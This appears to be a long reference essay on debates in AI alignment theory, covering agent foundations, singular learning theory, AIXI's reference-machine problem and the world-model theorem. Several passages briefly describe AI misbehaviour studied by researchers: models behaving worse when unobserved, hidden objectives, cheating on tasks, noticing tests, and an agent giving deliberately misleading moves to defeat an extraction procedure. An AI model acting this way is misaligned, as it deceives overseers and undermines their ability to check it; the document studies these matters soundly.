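The critic thinks many theorists have learned the wrong lesson from the history of science. They have read about pure mathematics that later turned out to describe nature, and conclude that elegant mathematics tends to be useful. They rarely hear about the elegant mathematics that never described anything, which the critic believes is the vast majority. A favourite story is that Einstein, when asked what he would have done if eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. The critic regards this as one memorable story that doesn't show how scientists usually succeed.

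The commenter aysja replied with a list of concepts that came from thought before experiment, including Turing machines, information theory and Leo Szilard's answer to the puzzle of Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two boxes of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. This heats one box and cools the other, apparently without any work being done, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. In 1929 Szilard argued that obtaining the information the demon uses produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removes, so the law holds.

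Most experiments are forgotten too, aysja added, and nobody concludes that experiment is a bad method. The value of the successes matters as well as their frequency. Suppose one theory in a thousand succeeds, but each success is worth ten thousand typical experiments. Then the average theory is worth ten experiments, and theory is an excellent use of effort. But nobody knows the real success rate, because the failures go missing from the record.

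The critic answered that scientists discard failed ideas *because* they compare them with observations. Someone who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is wrong for its purpose. The critic also separated thought experiments, which make up most of aysja's list, from formal mathematics, and claimed that Altair's approach had "failed universally". That claim goes too far, because no experiment decided whether Turing's 1936 proof was correct, though people needed real computers to learn how much it mattered.

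The examples aysja gives partly support each side. Physicists did not confirm Landauer's limit in the laboratory until 2012, about half a century after he proposed it. A sound idea can go untested for decades, so the lack of a test after a few years is weak evidence against agent foundations. But Szilard and Landauer reasoned from thermodynamics, which experiments on gases and engines had already confirmed. Erwin Schrödinger, another of aysja's examples, predicted that genes would be made of an "aperiodic crystal", a solid with an orderly but non-repeating structure. He drew on measurements of how often X-rays cause mutations. All three relied on other people's experiments, even though their own ideas had not yet been tested. Agent foundations has no comparable set of confirmed laws about agents, though Altair believes that researchers already know the basic laws they need.

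MIRI's results are a fairer sample than the famous successes, because reviewers judged them before anyone knew what would become of them. Reviewers rated *Inductive Coherence* poorly, along with a paper on learning from feedback that arrives after long delays. One reviewer called the second paper's setup "far too general to be analyzable theoretically or useful practically". Soares agreed with nearly all of that review, and said that neither paper was compelling alone but that he was interested in how they fit together. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements and the other a way to learn from statistical patterns, but the simplest methods for each turned out to be incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which does both.

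Open Philanthropy (2017) then renewed MIRI's funding sooner than it had planned and raised it to $3.75 million over three years. A major reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, based on most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

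This episode supports aysja's claim that counting unimpressive papers is a poor way to judge a line of theory, since two such papers led to a much better result. It doesn't show that the theory works on real systems, because the researcher admired the mathematics but nobody in the episode used it to make an AI system safer. To answer the selection objection properly, someone would need to list many theoretical programmes at their start, including obscure ones, and track how many prove useful.

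### Whether computation is a fair comparison

Altair's comparison with computation may also depend on a lucky choice of example. The critic accepts that people found a simple and exact definition of computation, but thinks this may have been close to a one-off, because people have failed to define many other ideas that make intuitive sense. The critic quotes Conor Leahy, an AI researcher, who doubts that words such as "metaphilosophy" refer to any single thing. Anyone who models agent foundations on computation is assuming that agency can also be defined exactly.

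The critic also quotes an old argument by Richard Ngo, who has written widely on alignment. Ngo accepted that people who looked for simple laws of planetary motion were on the right track, but he thought the same approach would work badly for sociologists studying happiness or investors trying to predict which startups will succeed. He later joined the thread to say that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't explain there what had persuaded him.

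Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic to Altair, suggested that agency might turn out to resemble the subjects of complex systems research, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate much of the rest. His example was Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's metabolic rate rises with roughly the three-quarters power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists discovered this by measuring animals. Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived it from the properties of the networks, such as blood vessels, that carry supplies around the body. If agency is like metabolism, theorists who make no measurements may never learn which facts they need to explain.

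Defenders can reply that computation also looked vague until people defined it. Mathematicians in the early 1930s talked about "effective" procedures without defining them precisely. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing then proposed very different definitions, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Information was also a loose everyday notion until Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical measure in 1948. So computation is not the only vague idea that people have managed to make precise, and it would have been hard to tell in advance which ideas would work out.

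The agreement among those definitions also suggests a way to test, without experiments, whether agency has a clean definition. If researchers working from different starting points produced definitions of an agent that picked out the same systems, this would be good evidence that it does. By Altair's account, they have not yet done so. Another commenter, Kaarel, doubts that there will be a single theory of agents. He expects a broad field more like philosophy or engineering, with branches as different as Turing's work on computation and Chomsky's on syntax. Computation could then be a good model for some branches and a poor one for others.

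Even with a clean definition, theorists would still need to make some measurements. The critic gives the example of an algorithm that takes 10¹⁰⁰ × *n* steps to solve a problem of size *n*. Complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with the size of a problem, counts this algorithm as efficient because its running time grows only in proportion to *n*, but nobody could finish running it even for *n* = 1. Computer scientists need to know the constants to tell whether such a result is useful, and users of a theory of agents would need similar facts about the systems they apply it to.

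## The case for assuming neural networks, or for repeating experiments on each new system

Some researchers see options besides theories of every possible agent and methods made for language models. One group studies neural networks in general because it expects future AI to consist of them too. Another group experiments on language models and plans to repeat the experiments on whatever comes next.

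### How much to assume

Alignment researchers want to control systems that nobody has built yet, but they can observe only existing ones, so they have to make assumptions about future systems. Each added assumption lets them prove more or learn more from experiments, but it may turn out to be false, and then any results that depend on it fail too.

People who favour studying neural networks in general think agent foundations assumes too little. Much of its older work assumed only that an AI would maximise expected utility, and it is hard to align a system while knowing almost nothing else about it. They accept that methods found by trial and error on today's chatbots may assume too much. Soares, for example, predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many new areas but its good behaviour does not extend to them. General facts about how networks learn might still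 hold after such a change, even if particular training methods stopped working.

An assumption about a system's internal structure can also be safer than one about its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will behave much like an expected-utility maximiser. A theory of neural networks would still apply to a network with inconsistent preferences, whereas the coherence theorems would not.

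Studying networks also helps researchers predict which goal a network will learn in training. Developers reward behaviour rather than writing a goal into the network, so it may learn an unintended goal that earns the same rewards. To predict which goal it learns, researchers need to know its inductive bias, meaning which solutions training tends to produce among the many that fit the data. Supporters of this research admit that it won't tell anyone which goal an AI *should* have.

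A general fact about how neural networks learn could help predict how an AI's capabilities will develop. For example, Max Tegmark's research group proposed in 2023 that networks learn many separate skills, roughly in order of usefulness. If so, a small set of skills that made an AI far more capable would be unlikely to appear late in training, because the network would have learned them early. That would be evidence against one kind of sharp left turn, though other researchers dispute findings of this sort.

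All this depends on future AI using neural networks. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a common argument that it will, which is that the human brain is a neural network and is generally intelligent. The post compares AI designs to a family tree and discusses how recent an ancestor future systems will share with language models. Yann LeCun thinks the first human-level systems may use deep learning without being language models, in which case general results about deep learning would still apply. Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else, and those results might describe only part of such a system. The comparison with the brain is also limited, because nobody has shown that brains learn by gradient descent. Brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects could be a neural network and still learn in a way that today's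 theories don't describe.

### Singular learning theory

The most developed theory of this kind in alignment is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has worked on for more than two decades. It starts from the fact that different settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can produce exactly the same behaviour. For instance, if a network multiplies two weights together, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. The standard formulas of classical statistics require each setting to give a different result, so they fail for such networks. Watanabe's theory instead measures how much room each solution takes up among the possible settings.

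Suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*. If its error is *a*² + *b*², both weights must be near zero for the error to be small, and the settings with an error below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If its error is *a*², then *b* can take any value, and the low-error settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area 100-fold but the strip's only tenfold. In general, the volume of low-error settings shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A solution with a low λ needs fewer weights to be set precisely, and in that sense it is simpler.

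Watanabe's main results are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After *n* examples, it scores a solution at about *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity, and favours the solution with the lowest score. It can therefore favour a simple solution over a more accurate one when *n* is small.

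*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how training could go wrong even with perfect data. If the aligned solution has an error 0.01 lower than a misaligned one but a λ 10 higher, the learner will favour the misaligned solution until *n*/log *n* reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. Developers who stopped before then would get a simplified version of what they wanted, although their data pointed to the right behaviour.

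This mathematics doesn't require a transformer, or even a neural network. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) includes Boltzmann machines and mixtures of normal distributions among the models with this kind of redundancy.

Joar Skalse thinks the theory is too general to explain why networks do well on new data. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he points out that which functions a Bayesian learner tends to learn depends on its starting probabilities and on which function each setting of the weights produces, and the theory specifies neither. One could build a learner in which the solution with the lowest λ is a complicated function that predicts badly. A commenter replied that λ is meant to measure only how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, not how complicated the function is in itself.

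Both can be right, and if they are, researchers have to measure λ again for each architecture. Skalse adds that changing the architecture often has a very large effect on how a network generalises, while changing the optimiser usually has a much smaller one. So the definition of λ still applies to a new network, but researchers can't reuse a measured value or any prediction that relied on it.

### Learning by small steps

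John Wentworth wrote at the end of 2025 that singular learning theory, or something like it, is "probably a necessary foundational tool" for finding out how networks represent the world. A commenter disagreed, because the basic theory describes a learner that compares every setting of the weights against all the data. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent or a similar method, which starts from one setting and changes it in small steps, so they can only learn solutions that those steps can reach.

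The commenter gave the example of a solution with 1,000 parts. If it is useless until every part is in place, no small step brings the network noticeably closer, and the number of steps needed grows like *e* to the power 1,000*c*, where *c* is a constant that depends on the learning method. If the network can instead learn the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, the number grows like *e* to the power 50*c*. With *c* at 0.1, the first number is about 10⁴³ and the second is about 150. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but there are known tasks of the first kind, such as telling whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of a string of bits is odd or even. Knowing part of the subset doesn't help, and SGD takes exponentially long to learn the task.

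In *My impression of singular learning theory*, another critic saw no mechanism that would pull SGD towards the highly redundant solutions that matter most in Watanabe's theory. Larsson (2026) has since suggested one in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. Suppose a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, has error *a*⁴*b*², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The error rises more gently around *a* = 0 than around *b* = 0, so λ is lower there, at ¼ instead of ½. By Larsson's calculation, a network that starts with *b* = 0 and takes small, noisy steps will wander until *a* reaches zero, and *a* will then stay at zero.

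Larsson also derives a general version for smooth error functions, in which the pull becomes extremely strong close to the more redundant solutions. But he assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the network starts with no error on its training data. He also hasn't proved that the noisy process converges to the behaviour he describes. His result makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it operates in a large language model.

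*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) addresses reachability. It models the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material, where some spaces are hard to get into. In this model, SGD ends up in each region with roughly the probability that a Bayesian learner would assign to it, adjusted for how easily SGD can reach it. Experiments on several models and datasets support this. The version published in 2026 restricts the claim to plain SGD, whereas developers of large models mostly use more elaborate optimisers. It also allows that training may never settle into a stable distribution.

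Experiments on transformers provide evidence too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Liam Carroll and others, who trained transformers on a simple statistical task. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a memorised one with a higher λ, as a Bayesian learner would with more data. Skalse has other criticisms, but he doesn't think the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent matters much, because the two behave similarly in experiments. However, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that learn from reward, describes the link to SGD as conjectural.

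Singular learning theory therefore assumes both that future AI will use neural networks and that their learning will resemble Bayesian learning closely enough. The second assumption is less certain for agents, whose actions affect the data they learn from. The theory's advantage over agent foundations is that researchers can test its assumptions now, and they have begun to. Still, a commenter on *Science of Deep Learning* ranks such research among the least useful things an alignment researcher could do, below both foundational theory and interpretability, and notes that several academic fields already study why deep learning succeeds.

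### When AI systems design their successors

Defenders of agent foundations also reply that even if the first dangerous AI is a neural network, the AIs it builds must preserve human values too. An aligned transformer might write a successor that searches through possible plans using ordinary code, or one that learns by the same rule as the human brain. A theory of networks trained by gradient descent might then not apply to the system that mattered most. The defenders expect that stopping progress before that point would be as hard as stopping it today.

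The strength of this reply depends on who has to solve the later problem. If people can hand alignment research to the first aligned systems, as Greenblatt suggested, those systems could develop the theory that their successors need, or decide to build only kinds of AI that they know how to align. Wentworth's objection that people would still have to recognise sound research also applies here, and aligned systems might be no better than people at slowing down competitors who wanted to build something else. The reply is a good reason for somebody to study agents in general eventually, but a weaker reason to do so before anyone knows how to align the first systems.

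### Running the experiments again

Other researchers defend work on language models without assuming that its findings will apply to other systems. They argue that much of this work will remain useful because researchers can repeat the experiments on new systems. The first AI capable of taking over from humans might not be a language model. It might combine a neural network with symbolic rules, for example, or learn to pursue goals before it learns much about the world. Researchers could still run many of the same experiments on it, provided that developers can train it to do specific things and that it isn't vastly more capable than people.

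Behavioural evaluations are the easiest experiments to repeat on a new system. A tester needs only an AI's inputs and outputs to check whether it will help with a cyberattack, or behave worse when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. The same tests, and much of the same software, would work on any system that can take them, whatever its design.

Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, to study the misbehaviour and practise detecting it. In one kind of exercise, a team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers train a model on tasks that it can cheat at and see whether it starts to behave badly elsewhere. Researchers could repeat both exercises on a new kind of AI, perhaps with the same tasks.

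Interpretability is a harder case, but supporters expect one of its main methods, sparse decomposition, to carry over to other architectures. Researchers use it to split a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment, and work out what each one means from the inputs that activate it. A system with broad knowledge needs only a little of that knowledge for any one task, whatever its design, so a similar split should often be possible. People would also find a few components easier to follow than thousands. Supporters also hope that different systems will learn similar representations, which would let researchers translate between them.

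The same people list work that would not transfer, most clearly research on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. They worry more that a new system could generalise differently. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about the new system. Training that makes a language model misbehave realistically might produce quite artificial misbehaviour in another system. The new system might also be better at noticing that it is being tested. In each case, researchers could repeat the procedure and still misread the result.

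Engineers can use a theorem to learn something about a system before they build it, but they can't repeat an experiment on a new system until it exists. If the new AI is already dangerous by then, testing it is itself risky, though developers could begin with smaller versions. Much of what researchers have learned about which tests to trust would also no longer apply, since they learned it on language models.

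Even so, this argument weakens the case for theory, because theorists claim an advantage over other kinds of work, and some practical work applies as broadly as their theorems. A developer who limits what an AI can access and logs everything it does needs to assume only that the AI is a program running on a computer, which is a weaker assumption than that it has consistent preferences.

This can change the result of the earlier comparison between narrow work, worth *n*, and general work, worth *g*. At 10% confidence that today's kind of AI would survive, *n* had to be more than ten times *g* for narrow work to be the better choice, because narrow work lost all its value after a change. If it instead keeps half its value, because researchers can usefully repeat half of it, its expected value is 0.1*n* + 0.9 × 0.5*n*, or 0.55*n*, so *n* has to be only about 1.8 times *g*. If it keeps a fifth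 of its value, *n* has to be about 3.6 times *g*.

Nobody knows the true fraction, and it would probably be lower for a more radical change. It could be close to zero for the vastly superhuman systems Wentworth has in mind, which the argument for repeating experiments leaves out. But *g* is also uncertain. The calculation assumes that theory keeps all its value in every case, which its critics dispute.

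## What a result must satisfy to be architecture-independent

Theorists who expect a result to outlast today's AI might mean any of three things. The weakest is that the theorem will still be true, which holds for every theorem. A proof that a transformer with certain weights never prints a certain word would remain correct even if nobody ever ran a transformer again, but it would have nothing to apply to.

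They might instead mean that someone will be able to restate the principle behind the theorem on new foundations, as physicists did with Noether's. Wentworth hopes for this in *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*. Nobody can confirm such a claim until someone finds those foundations and proves the new version.

Or they might mean that the result will still help people align the new system. This is what the two sides disagree about. Critics of theory can accept that a theorem will stay true, and even that its principle will survive, but still deny that it will help.

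### Five tests

Most of the theorems in this debate have the form "every system in class C that meets assumption A has property K". For example, in the coherence theorems, C is anything that makes choices, A is that the choices are consistent, and K is that the system behaves as if it maximised expected utility.

A true statement of this form can still fail to help with a new system. The system may be outside C, or in C but not meet A. It may meet A only approximately, when the proof requires A to hold exactly. K may be too weak to provide the information people need. Or K may hold, but with no way to find it in the system or use it. Each failure suggests a test. The five tests below, and their names, are original to this reference.

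| Test | What a result needs in order to pass | A result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | C and A mention nothing about internal structure or the learning algorithm | A proof about what one layer of a transformer can compute |
| Fit | Real systems meet A, or nearly do | A theorem about perfectly consistent preferences, applied to people |
| Tolerance | K holds roughly when A holds roughly | The proof that rational players always betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, since a slight doubt about the other player can make cooperation worthwhile |
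| Content | K rules out something that matters | "Every system maximises some utility function" |
| Bridge | Someone can measure or build what K describes in a given system | A proof that a network encodes its goal somewhere, with no method for finding it |

A result that passes the scope test is architecture-independent in the usual sense, and anyone can check this by reading the theorem. Fit depends on the system as well as the theorem, so researchers have to check it again whenever the architecture changes, and they may have to rebuild the bridge too. An architecture-independent theorem can therefore be more useful for some architectures than for others.

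Doing well on every test at once is also hard, because a theorist who widens C has fewer facts to reason from and usually has to strengthen A or settle for a weaker K. Impossibility theorems partly avoid this tradeoff, since developers don't have to find anything inside a system before they can benefit from knowing that no system can do a certain thing.

### Universal induction

Solomonoff induction is about as general as a theory of learning can be, because it weighs every computable hypothesis and favours those with shorter programs. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

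The length of a program depends on the language, however, so theorists have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program once someone has written it in the machine's own language. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. If K_U(*x*) is the complexity of a string *x* on machine U, and K_V(*x*) is its complexity on machine V, then

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*,

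where *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of Lisp and Python. Anyone can run a Lisp program in Python by adding a Lisp interpreter written in Python. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program, so switching languages never adds more than that. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found the theorem independently in the 1960s.

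Even this theorem doesn't cover every universal machine. One could design a machine that accepts each program only as a row of ones whose length is the program's position in a list. A 20-bit program might then need about a million symbols and a 30-bit program about a billion, so no constant could bound the difference in length.

The constant can also be large. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even 100 bits matters in Solomonoff induction, which gives a hypothesis of complexity K a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. If two hypotheses are equally complex on one machine, they have even prior odds there, but a machine on which one of them is 100 bits simpler would favour that one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

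With enough data this stops mattering. If the disfavoured hypothesis makes each observation twice as likely as its rival does, 100 observations bring the odds back to even. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that some program could generate, the number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a change of machine adds only a limited number. A predictor that reads billions of words could easily tolerate those extra mistakes, but a regulator who has to decide whether to allow a new system after ten observations could not. The theorem passes the scope test almost completely, but it has little content for anyone who has to decide early. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

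### AIXI's reference machine

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action in 2000. His idealised agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with distant rewards counting for less. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists have used it as a standard for what a perfectly intelligent agent would do.

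AIXI also needs a reference machine, and no invariance theorem limits the damage a bad choice can do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this by constructing a bad machine. The construction starts with any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as doing nothing. It then adds an environment that seems ordinary while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. This environment has a very short program on the chosen machine, so AIXI gives it nearly all the weight. The machine is still universal because every ordinary environment keeps a little weight.

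With rewards between 0 and 1 and a parameter ε of 0.01, AIXI gives a weight of about 99% to the threat and 1% to everything else. Breaking the rule is then worth less than 0.01, so AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It also never learns that the threat is empty. The punishing environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations until AIXI breaks the rule, so following it never shifts weight from one to the other.

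Acting differs from predicting in this way because an agent's choices affect which data it receives, while a predictor receives the same data whatever it guesses. In a game that rewards AIXI for predicting bits, a bad choice of machine can make it follow a rule that gets only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half. The exception is an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, which predicts well on any machine because later punishments don't affect its choices.

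Allowing only small constants may not exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter estimate that the bad machine in this example can run any program written for the good one with only about 7 extra bits. Running the bad machine's programs on the good one takes roughly as many extra bits as describing the good machine, the rule and ε, which is few if these are simple. A 7-bit difference can therefore ruin an agent's performance for its whole lifetime, even though 100 bits would do limited harm to a predictor with plenty of data.

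Leike and Hutter also re-examined the proofs that AIXI is optimal. In 2002 Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy (a rule for choosing actions) does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He and Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing, because for any policy there is some computable environment that rewards it and punishes other policies. The 2002 theorem was correct and completely general, but it didn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, but only if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. With a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

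"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since it depends on the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. The choice of machine plays much the same role as inductive bias in neural networks, except that the theorist has to make it. So even a theory of agents as general as AIXI depends on a choice that resembles a choice of architecture.

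Leike and Hutter chose the bad machines deliberately and call them unnatural. They proved that AIXI's good behaviour can't be guaranteed for every machine. They didn't prove that AIXI would misbehave on an ordinary machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "ordinary". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find one based on how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he wanted turned out not to exist. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to choose the standard. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests arguing instead about the scheme for encoding programs, which amounts to the same choice but may be easier to have intuitions about.

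Another remedy is to make the agent explore. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Thompson sampling helps: the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example above, the agent would act as if the threat were empty about one time in a hundred, and would soon discover that it was empty. But if the threat were real, the agent would lose everything. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about an exploring agent called BayesExp, which approaches the best possible average performance on any machine. To do so, it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, so it would be hard to call safe.

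AIXI can also become reliable in environments where no mistake is permanent, provided that it looks further and further ahead. This restriction excludes the irreversible mistakes that alignment researchers worry about most.

### The world-model theorem

A more recent theorem assumes much less about the agent and more about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have an internal model of the world, in a particular sense, if it can reach a wide enough range of distant goals. According to the paper, this holds whatever the agent's architecture or training. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model, because an agent can keep looking at the world instead.

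The environment has a finite number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change. The agent can always see which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

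The agent is a deterministic policy, so it always chooses the same action given the same goal and history. Richens and colleagues assume only that it is competent, not that its preferences are consistent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's. They call this a regret bound. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

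They then show how to work out the environment's probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching its first move. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it, and a tester wants to find this figure. The tester gives the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left first, and then the door must open *at most* k times in 100 pushes, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open *more than* k times. A competent robot turns right if k is 10, because the door will almost certainly open more than 10 times, and turns left if k is 90.

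The tester raises k one step at a time and notes the value at which the robot first turns left. An optimal robot switches at 70, the median number of openings. A robot with a δ of 0.2 has to switch at 69, 70 or 71, since choosing the less likely option further from the median would lower its chance of success too much. The tester subtracts a half from the recorded value and divides by 100 to get an estimate within 0.015 of the true probability. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives estimates for the whole environment. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of such estimates with limited error.

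For a true probability *p*, they prove that the error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the door example, the goals have a depth of 201, with two steps for each push and one for the first turn. The formula gives an error of at most 0.051, so the robot does considerably better than the bound guarantees. A clumsier agent can still have an accurate model if it can pursue deeper goals. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.2, the goals must be about eight times deeper to give the same bound.

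The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. An agent that only pursues goals on the next step needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If all the actions have identical effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about those probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could extract even a rough model from such an agent's behaviour.

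### How the theorem does on the tests

The theorem passes the scope test. The agent could be a transformer, a hand-written planner or a person, as long as one can give it goals and see what it does. However, the theorem requires the agent to behave deterministically, which is a limitation because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this requirement if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices would reveal nothing. Without the requirement, the error bound for the door rises from about 0.05 to about 0.08.

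A bigger problem is that the result's assumptions don't fit real systems. No useful AI system sees the complete state of the world, and some actions in real environments are irreversible. Cifuentes, who works at Altair's group Dovetail, extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, but he calls this extension counterintuitive. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the hidden states, and an agent with unlimited time can reach any state by wandering at random. The agent therefore needs to know the odds only for its first choice, and it may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has.

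Cifuentes points out that the theorem might be false if the agent is penalized for taking too long. The theorem also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same to the agent, for example, it can meet such goals perfectly while knowing nothing about the world. Goals about observations are arguably more realistic, because developers can reward only what somebody or something detects. His extension therefore widens the theorem's scope much more than it improves its fit to realistic goals.

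Cifuentes makes the competence assumption more realistic. The original theorem assumes that the agent can handle every goal up to depth *n*, although its proof uses only a few very complicated ones. Cifuentes assumes competence only on goals with two alternatives, such as "make the door open five times in a row, or make it stay shut eight times in a row". The error for a deterministic agent also shrinks faster as the depth grows, roughly as (log *n*)/*n* instead of 1/√*n*.

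The theorem tolerates imperfect agents better than most results about ideal agents do, because δ and *n* measure how far an agent falls short. But the guarantee is worthless if an agent fails completely at even one relevant goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that all broke this assumption, failing completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A simplified version of their procedure still recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps (using goals of depth 10) and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps (using goals of depth 200 or more).

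This is encouraging, but the agents were an easy case. Each had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, although the procedure couldn't look at that model. The experiment shows that the procedure can use behaviour alone to recover a model that already exists, but not how well it would work on a neural network trained without one, which is the case where people would learn something new from the theorem.

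The theorem rules out an agent that reliably reaches distant goals while knowing little about what its actions lead to. The good regulator theorem of 1970 proves less. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but as Richens and colleagues explain, they proved only that the controller must respond in a fixed way to each state. Even a controller that does the same thing in every state meets that condition.

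It is less clear how much the content helps with alignment. A model of what an agent knows about doors doesn't reveal what the agent wants, and the procedure requires the tester to set the goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use extracted models to check an AI's plans in areas that people don't understand well, but the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an action causes a disaster once in a thousand tries, the error with the same depth and δ as before can be as large as 0.0035, more than three times the disaster's probability, so the agent could treat the disaster as impossible and still meet the bound.

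The title can also suggest more than Richens and colleagues prove. People use "world model" for predictive models, video generators, learned simulators and several other things, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and colleagues mean only that the environment's probabilities can be worked out from the agent's behaviour. They say they haven't shown that the agent uses this information to plan.

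The theorem's proof is a procedure that one can run on an agent to extract its model, which is unusual for such a general result. The procedure needs no access to the network, so it would work even on a system whose weights a company keeps secret. But it has to estimate every transition probability separately. Those 20 states and 5 actions give 2,000 probabilities, which take about 14,000 questions to estimate if the tester searches efficiently with 100 tries per goal. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to test this way. The procedure also depends on the agent pursuing each test goal competently. An agent that deliberately made misleading first moves under questioning would break the regret bound, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the extracted model is accurate.

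The theorem's link between the model and behaviour is independent of architecture, but the theorem doesn't locate the model inside a network. The network produces the behaviour, so the information must be in there somewhere, but it could be spread across millions of weights in a form that no existing tool can read. Similarly, someone might be able to work out a game's rules from a complete list of its best moves, even though none of the rules are on the list. Researchers still need probes or similar tools to find out what a network represents at a given moment, or to change what it represents, and they may have to refit those tools even when only the network's weights or its environment change.

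Probes can also succeed where the procedure fails. If an agent knows its environment well but plans so badly that it breaks the regret bound, the procedure could underestimate its knowledge, while a probe might still find it. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs about its environment, even if they are wrong, as long as the agent pursues its goals nearly optimally *by its own model*. This variant would be more useful for detecting dangerous misconceptions, but it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

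### How far down independence must go

High-Actuation Spaces researchers would say that passing the scope test is not enough. They think alignment work assumes a stable substrate, such as today's graphics processors. But a highly adaptable system might change its substrate or mechanisms, and researchers would then understand mechanisms it no longer used. *Management of Substrate Sensitive AI Capabilities*, a post based on the ideas of the researcher Sahil, extends the warning to much of the rest of AI safety. The post favours an approach called Live Theory but doesn't claim that it is the only solution.

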